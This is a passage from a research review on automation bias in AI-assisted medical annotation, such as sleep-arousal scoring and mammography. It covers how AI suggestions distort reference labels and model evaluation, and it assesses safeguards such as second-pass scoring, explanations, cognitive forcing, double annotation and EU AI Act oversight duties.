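Taking a majority vote among more annotators would not necessarily help. If 60 percent of annotators would accept a particular wrong suggestion, a majority of three will include it 65 percent of the time and a majority of nine 73 percent of the time. Levy and colleagues observed wrong suggestions that were accepted this often. Three of the five clinicians who saw the phrase "of the superior segment branch" already marked kept the mark, though the phrase contained unnecessary words and nobody in the other groups marked it. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten clinicians, most of those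 who saw the label "persistence", accepted it, though the vocabulary defines the term as mental perseverance. A majority vote would therefore have put that label in the dataset.

The consensus in the sleep experiment avoids this problem because it used only unaided marks.

### Testing a model on labels it helped to make

A model looks better than it is when its suggestions have shaped the labels used to test it. Suppose a recording contains 100 real events, and detectors A and B each find 80 of them and make 20 false suggestions. The detectors are equally good and make their errors independently. Annotators build the reference standard by correcting detector A's output. They keep its 80 correct suggestions, wrongly accept 10 of its 20 false ones and find 10 of the 20 events it missed.

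The reference standard now has 100 marks, of which 90 are real events and 10 are false. Detector A matches 90 of the 100 marks. Detector B matches 80 percent of the real events and none of the false ones, for a total of 72.

| F1 | Against the real events | Against the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Detector B | 0.80 | 0.72 |

A developer comparing the two detectors on this dataset would wrongly conclude that A was much better. If the annotators had checked only A's suggestions, verification bias would have raised A's apparent recall to 100 percent.

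In *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), pathologists labelled 893 pathology reports by editing a language model's draft. A language model that extracts cancer data scored 92.0 percent when tested against these labels. To check whether the draft had influenced the labels, the pathologists also labelled 196 of the reports without it. Agreement, measured by kappa, differed by an average of 0.015 with and without the draft, and Chow and colleagues conclude that the draft did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

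This makes a large general effect unlikely, but an average over many kinds of information could hide a larger effect on the few that require judgment. A more direct test would score the model on the 196 reports twice, once against each set of labels, but Chow and colleagues used the labels made with the draft as the reference for every result. The model's accuracy fell to 77.5 percent on 242 reports from elsewhere, but those reports were older and more varied, so we can't tell from the drop how much the draft had helped.

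A study of EEG experts shows how much such circular scoring can matter, although the circularity there involved people. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) had five to seven experts review 604 recordings for prolonged or near-continuous seizure activity. Some authors work for the company that makes the AI they tested. The researchers scored each expert against the majority of all the experts, and then against a majority that excluded the expert's own vote.

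The full majority identified eight cases, and the first expert had found six of them, a sensitivity of 75 percent. Without that expert's vote, three of the six lost their majority. That left five cases, of which the expert had found three, or 60 percent. Across all seven experts, median sensitivity fell from 75 to 60 percent. With so few cases, the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it shows that counting an expert's own vote in the reference labels can raise that expert's measured sensitivity.

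The AI in that study did not contribute to the reference standard. A model that supplies suggestions to every annotator may influence several votes at once, so the effect on its score could be larger than the effect on a single expert's score.

### Training on labels with gaps

A model trained on corrected labels can also inherit the earlier model's misses. Developers often treat every unmarked stretch as an example of what not to mark, so a missed event leaves the training data with one fewer example of an event and also trains the new model to leave similar events unmarked.

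The results of Levy and colleagues suggest how strong this effect could be. Clinicians with pre-annotations marked only 31 percent of the compound terms that the software had left unmarked, while clinicians working alone marked 64 percent. A model that couldn't tell the marked compound terms from the unmarked ones, and learned the more common answer, would learn to leave them all unmarked from the first group's labels and to mark them all from the second group's.

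These missing labels may be the most valuable ones for training, because annotators are leaving out concepts the model doesn't recognize. Agrawal and colleagues found that the best system in a 2019 competition labelled common medical concepts correctly 95.3 percent of the time, but only 69.3 percent of the time for concepts absent from its training data.

Repeated training can still improve a model, as long as annotators keep finding some of the events it misses. Suppose a detector finds 60 percent of events and annotators add half of the rest, so the labels contain 80 percent. If the next detector finds 90 percent of the labeled events, its recall is 72 percent. With further rounds, recall would level off at about 82 percent. Training once on complete labels would have given 90 percent. The limit would be lower if annotators searched less carefully as the detector improved.

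Levy and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop but did not train a model to measure it. Medical projects already work in a similar way. *A textual dataset of de-identified health records in Spanish and Catalan* describes 2,000 hospital documents labeled with the help of models, which suggested labels and learned from newly annotated documents as the work went on. An experienced annotator revised every document, which should have removed many errors, but a reviser also starts from existing labels and may overlook the same missing ones.

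*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in a South Korean hospital, where two ophthalmologists mark signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In a test on 36 images, one marked each image with an AI's suggestions and the other without them. The suggestions saved no significant time, but the ophthalmologists confirmed significantly more lesions with them. On the images with the most lesions, nearly all of the increase was in microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that doctors easily miss.

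The researchers interpret the additional lesions as better detection, but some could be false positives, because no independent reference standard showed which were real. In a separate test of detectors trained on the hospital's images, about 45 percent of the best detector's suggestions were wrong. Kim, Chang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of automation bias but leave the rate of false confirmations to future research. The labels that doctors produce during routine reading are still used to update the model.

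## Ways to limit over-reliance and how well they work

Few safeguards against over-reliance address both commission and omission errors. Making annotators examine each suggestion can prevent commission errors, but it doesn't help them find events the AI missed, because those events have no suggestion to examine. Most safeguards also take time, which laboratories hope to save by using AI.

### Marking the recording alone first

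Second-pass assistance mainly targets omission errors. Annotators search the whole recording before they see any suggestions, so they can't skip a stretch because the AI marked nothing there. Software can enforce this order by hiding the suggestions until the first pass is complete.

In the sleep-arousal experiment, the eight scorers' arousal counts were closer to the hospital laboratory's with second-pass assistance than with AI-first assistance. Kraft and colleagues report typical undercounts of 14 percent in the best second-pass condition and 43 percent in the worst AI-first condition. On average, second-pass assistance reduced the undercount by 24 percentage points.

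However, the difference may come from the patients. Each of the four conditions used a different patient, and all eight scorers saw the same patient in the same condition. The statistically significant result therefore shows only that the scorers consistently undercounted less on the two second-pass patients. For those two patients, the AI suggested 45 percent more arousals than the laboratory had marked over the whole night (31 percent more in the hours the scorers reviewed). For the two AI-first patients, it suggested only 12 percent more over the whole night. A scorer who accepted the same share of suggestions under both arrangements would have undercounted less in the second pass.

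The scorers also rarely deleted marks in the second pass, so their counts could hardly go down. On average, this brought them closer to the laboratory's high counts but further from the experts' consensus.

*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* offers a better test of whether deciding first protects people from wrong advice. Six breast radiologists saw the AI's grade before making their own decision in some cases and after it in others. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they followed wrong advice in 36.1 percent of cases when they saw it first. When they had already decided, they abandoned a correct grade for the AI's wrong one in 33.9 percent. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because some radiologists who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake alone. Even so, deciding first seems to have given little protection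 against commission errors. The study provides less evidence about omission errors, because the AI graded every mammogram.

The extra pass adds considerable time. In the sleep experiment, the median time to score about three hours of sleep with explanations was 66 minutes for second-pass assistance and 36 minutes for AI-first assistance. Without explanations, the medians were 38 and 18 minutes. The second-pass times include the unaided scoring, so they don't show how much time AI-first assistance saves compared with using no AI.

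Six of the eight scorers preferred AI-first assistance. One said it was faster and gave them more confidence, while another thought it easier for experienced scorers but "somewhat tempting for newcomers". Kraft and colleagues suggest AI-first assistance for routine work and a second pass for audits, teaching and difficult cases. This is sensible given the extra time a second pass takes, but their experiment provides only weak evidence that the second pass is more accurate.

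### Explaining the suggestions

Explanations target commission errors by helping annotators judge whether a suggestion has a sound basis. In the sleep experiment, they showed the AI's confidence over time, its decision threshold, and the parts of each signal that had most influenced a suggestion. Kraft and colleagues measured their effect with a ratio:

Relative F1 = F1 of the scorer with the AI / F1 of the AI alone

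In the second pass, relative F1 was about 30 percent higher with explanations than without. All the scores below use the laboratory's marks as the reference standard.

| Condition (one patient each) | Scorers' mean F1 | AI's own F1 | Relative F1 | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pass, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 |
| Second pass, without explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 |
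| AI-first, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 |
| AI-first, without explanations | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 |

About half of the 30 percent increase in relative F1 comes from the AI's own lower score. In the second pass, the scorers' F1 was 13 percent higher with explanations, but the AI's F1 was 12 percent lower on that patient, which also raises the ratio between them. A scorer who ignored the AI completely and had an F1 of 0.50 on both patients would have a relative F1 of 0.76 on the patient with explanations and 0.67 on the other, an apparent gain of 14 percent even though the explanations had no effect. With AI-first assistance, the scorers' F1 was lower with explanations, but their relative F1 was higher.

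Kraft and colleagues used the ratio because scorers have less to gain from an AI that does badly on a patient. They warn that a high ratio may only mean scorers stayed close to the AI's suggestions. But no formula can fully separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the patient when each condition has only one patient.

A fairer comparison uses the same scorers' unaided counts for the same patient as the baseline. Kraft and colleagues convert each count into an accuracy score, which is 1 for a perfect count and falls as the error grows. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.82 with explanations and from 0.73 to 0.78 without them. Neither gain was statistically significant, so explanations may have helped, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

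The explanations made the scorers more trusting. On a ten-point scale, they rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without, compared with 8.4 for confidence in their own manual scoring. They also added more marks in the second pass when they had explanations, although this too was on a different patient. The explanations showed that the AI relied heavily on breathing and pulse rather than the EEG, which was a reason for caution. One scorer noticed that the AI used very different data from a human scorer, but the group's ratings suggest that this did little to reduce trust.

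The mammography study found a much clearer benefit from adding heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice fell from 36.1 to 17.8 percent when they saw the advice before deciding, and from 33.9 to 17.2 percent when they had already decided. The odds of following wrong advice fell by about 60 percent in the raw counts, and by 44 and 39 percent respectively after statistical adjustment.

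Heatmaps may help less in practice, for two reasons. The session with heatmaps came last, after the radiologists had worked with the flawed AI. The researchers also created the errors by shifting the AI's grade by one category. If the heatmap still reflected the original grade, it could have contradicted the altered one, giving the radiologists a clue that a real error wouldn't provide.

Explanations probably help most when they make an error quick to spot. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. A sleep scorer checks a suggested arousal by looking at the EEG, which is already most of the task. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that good rationales from a language model made readers of chest images more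 likely to take correct advice, but may also have led them to trust wrong advice.

Explanations roughly doubled the median working time in the sleep experiment, partly because the protocol required scorers to engage with them. Scorers got faster as they became familiar with the explanations.

### Choosing the decision threshold

A stricter threshold reduces commission errors but creates more opportunities for omission errors.

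The four sleep scorers who wanted a higher threshold were mainly concerned about time. One complained that false arousals caused delays, because inspecting a suggestion and deciding about it took longer than simply marking an arousal. In mammography, the concern is missed cancers. Taib and colleagues found that readers did much worse on cancers the AI had missed, and they want developers to account for this effect when setting thresholds.

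The better threshold depends on how well annotators search the stretches the AI leaves unflagged. Suppose the AI's recall is 95 percent with a lenient threshold and 80 percent with a strict one, and annotators accept 90 percent of correct suggestions. If they also find 67 percent of the events the AI misses, as the sleep scorers did for arousals in general when working alone, the strict threshold lowers their recall only from 89 to 85 percent. If they check only the suggestions, their recall falls from about 86 to 72 percent. A laboratory should therefore find out whether its scorers still search the rest of the recording before it raises the threshold.

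The laboratory is probably also best placed to choose the threshold. A developer doesn't know the consequences of misses and false positives there, and if every scorer chose their own threshold, patients' arousal indexes would depend even more on who scored them. Six of the eight scorers didn't want an adjustable slider. Kraft and colleagues suggest offering two or three tested settings instead. To choose between them, a laboratory would need some recordings that its own experts had marked without AI.

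### Forcing people to think first

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses, called cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt hasty decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 online participants to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions and explanations, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

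The researchers tested three forcing designs. Participants had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. Results did not differ significantly among the three designs, so the table combines them and compares them with ordinary explanations and with no AI.

| Identifying the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanations only | Forcing designs |
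|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. When the AI was wrong, participants did better with forcing than with explanations alone, but still much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy was no better than with explanations alone. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72 percent of the time with explanations alone and 67 percent with forcing, so forcing may have made them reject some good advice.

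Participants found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations. Those who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so users' ratings are a poor guide to which design is safest. When participants had to choose both the ingredient and its best replacement, forcing significantly helped only those who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

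The benefits of forcing may not carry over to clinical decisions. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias, and also mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

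A warning that varied with the case had a more encouraging result. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians who had been trained to use AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained serious planted errors for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a red, yellow or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the group without the warnings (95 percent interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

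The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The case ratings seem more promising because physicians could use them to see where to look more carefully. For arousals, a second detector could rate each suggestion similarly, but it would add little if it was trained on the same laboratory's marks and made the same mistakes.

The time that forcing adds grows with the number of suggestions. A 30-second wait is tolerable for a single diagnosis, but the sleep detector made 210 suggestions in six hours of recording, so waiting for each one would take an hour and three-quarters. Forcing people to think about suggestions also doesn't help them find events the model didn't suggest. Of Buçinca and colleagues' three designs, only having people decide before they see the suggestion carries over easily to event annotation, where it amounts to second-pass assistance.

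### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

Some annotation tools keep a pre-filled label unless the annotator removes it, so an error can remain because nobody looked at it. Requiring an explicit decision on every suggestion would prevent this. The sleep scorers' software had no such requirement, but its default was safer because it discarded any suggestion that a scorer ignored.

Over-reliance also depends on how much effort it takes to reject a suggestion. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected. Asking annotators for a reason only when they reject a suggestion would probably have the same effect. Letting them accept or reject with a single keypress would keep the effort equal.

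Required rejection targets only commission errors. To reduce omission errors, a tool could also make annotators confirm that each page without suggestions contains no event. At one second per page, this would add about 12 minutes for six hours of sleep, but annotators might soon start confirming pages without looking at them.

Another prompt could ask scorers to reconsider their own marks that have no matching suggestion, since the sleep scorers rarely deleted anything. None of these prompts seems to have been tested in event annotation, and this last one would be risky with a detector that misses many events.

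### Training and planted errors

Training can target both false positives and misses, and experts often recommend it. The mammography researchers propose teaching radiologists about common AI failures and discussing cases where the radiologists and the AI disagree. They didn't test either measure.

General warnings seem to have little effect. Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite being warned. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had already received AI training, and the added warnings still improved their scores. Medical schools are trying more practical formats. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then practiced with a chatbot.

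The examples used in training may also matter. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Beck and colleagues' own experiment varied whether the first three AI figures were right or wrong and found no clear effect. Kraft and colleagues trained their scorers on the patient for whom the detector worked best, which was a reasonable way to teach them the software but may have given them too high an opinion of the AI. Showing only failures could make scorers trust the AI too little, since people who see an algorithm make mistakes may reject it even when it is more accurate than they are.

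Useful training on an arousal detector would cover its specific weaknesses, such as suggesting arousals while the patient is awake. It should also explain the difference between recall and precision, which scorer HU-5 may have confused.

Planted errors let annotators practice catching mistakes. An instructor adds false suggestions to a recording to target commission errors, hides some correct ones to target omission errors, and later shows the annotator which errors they missed. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them.

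In medical annotation, researchers have used planted errors to measure automation bias, but there is little evidence that practice with such errors reduces the bias. The experiment by Vinas and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would, because physicians who saw 60 patient outcomes did not learn that the AI's labels were meaningless. But those physicians had to infer the error from recovery rates, whereas feedback on a planted error would be direct.

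Planted errors should also resemble the detector's real mistakes and lie in places where experts agree, or the feedback may itself be wrong. Measuring how well one person resists them takes many examples. If a scorer accepts 3 of 10 planted errors, their true acceptance rate could be about 7 to 65 percent, and 15 of 50 still leaves a range of 18 to 45 percent. Using old recordings is safer because a planted error can't then end up in a patient's report.

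### Independent double annotation

In independent double annotation, two people mark the same recording without seeing each other's work, and a third settles their disagreements. This can catch both false positives and misses. If each annotator finds 67 percent of events and they miss events independently, at least one of them will find 89 percent. To guard against over-reliance, at least one of the two must work without the AI, because otherwise their errors may not be independent.

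Double annotation of arousals takes a lot of expert time because experts disagree so often. At the median F1 of 0.57 that Pitkänen and colleagues found, two scorers who make 100 marks each will agree on 57 and leave 86, 43 from each, for a third expert to settle. The third expert should not see the AI's suggestions either, at least until they have decided.

To save time, a laboratory could have a second person annotate only a sample of recordings without AI. Like an audit of the unflagged time, this would reveal misses, but it would also show which false positives the AI had encouraged. It would not correct recordings outside the sample. Double annotation is a standard way to build reference labels, but it has not been tested as a routine defense against automation bias in event annotation.

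### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an independent safety assessment. This probably includes most software that detects arousals or seizures for diagnosis.

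These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as adopted would apply them from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A separate duty to ensure that staff know enough about the AI they use took effect in February 2025, though the Commission's proposal would weaken it.

Article 14 does not set a maximum rate of over-reliance or require providers to use any particular safeguard. A provider might try to comply with a warning in the manual, but awareness alone did not protect Skitka's students from over-reliance. AHRQ, the US healthcare research agency, also cautions that clinicians do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. Testing how often users catch the system's errors, including events it fails to flag, would give stronger evidence that oversight is effective.

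Software used only to label research data is usually not a medical device, so Article 14 would not normally cover it. But if developers use the labels to train a high-risk system, Article 10 requires them to manage how the data were annotated and to check for biases that could affect patients' health. For labels made with AI suggestions, a thorough check would include having annotators relabel a sample without the suggestions.
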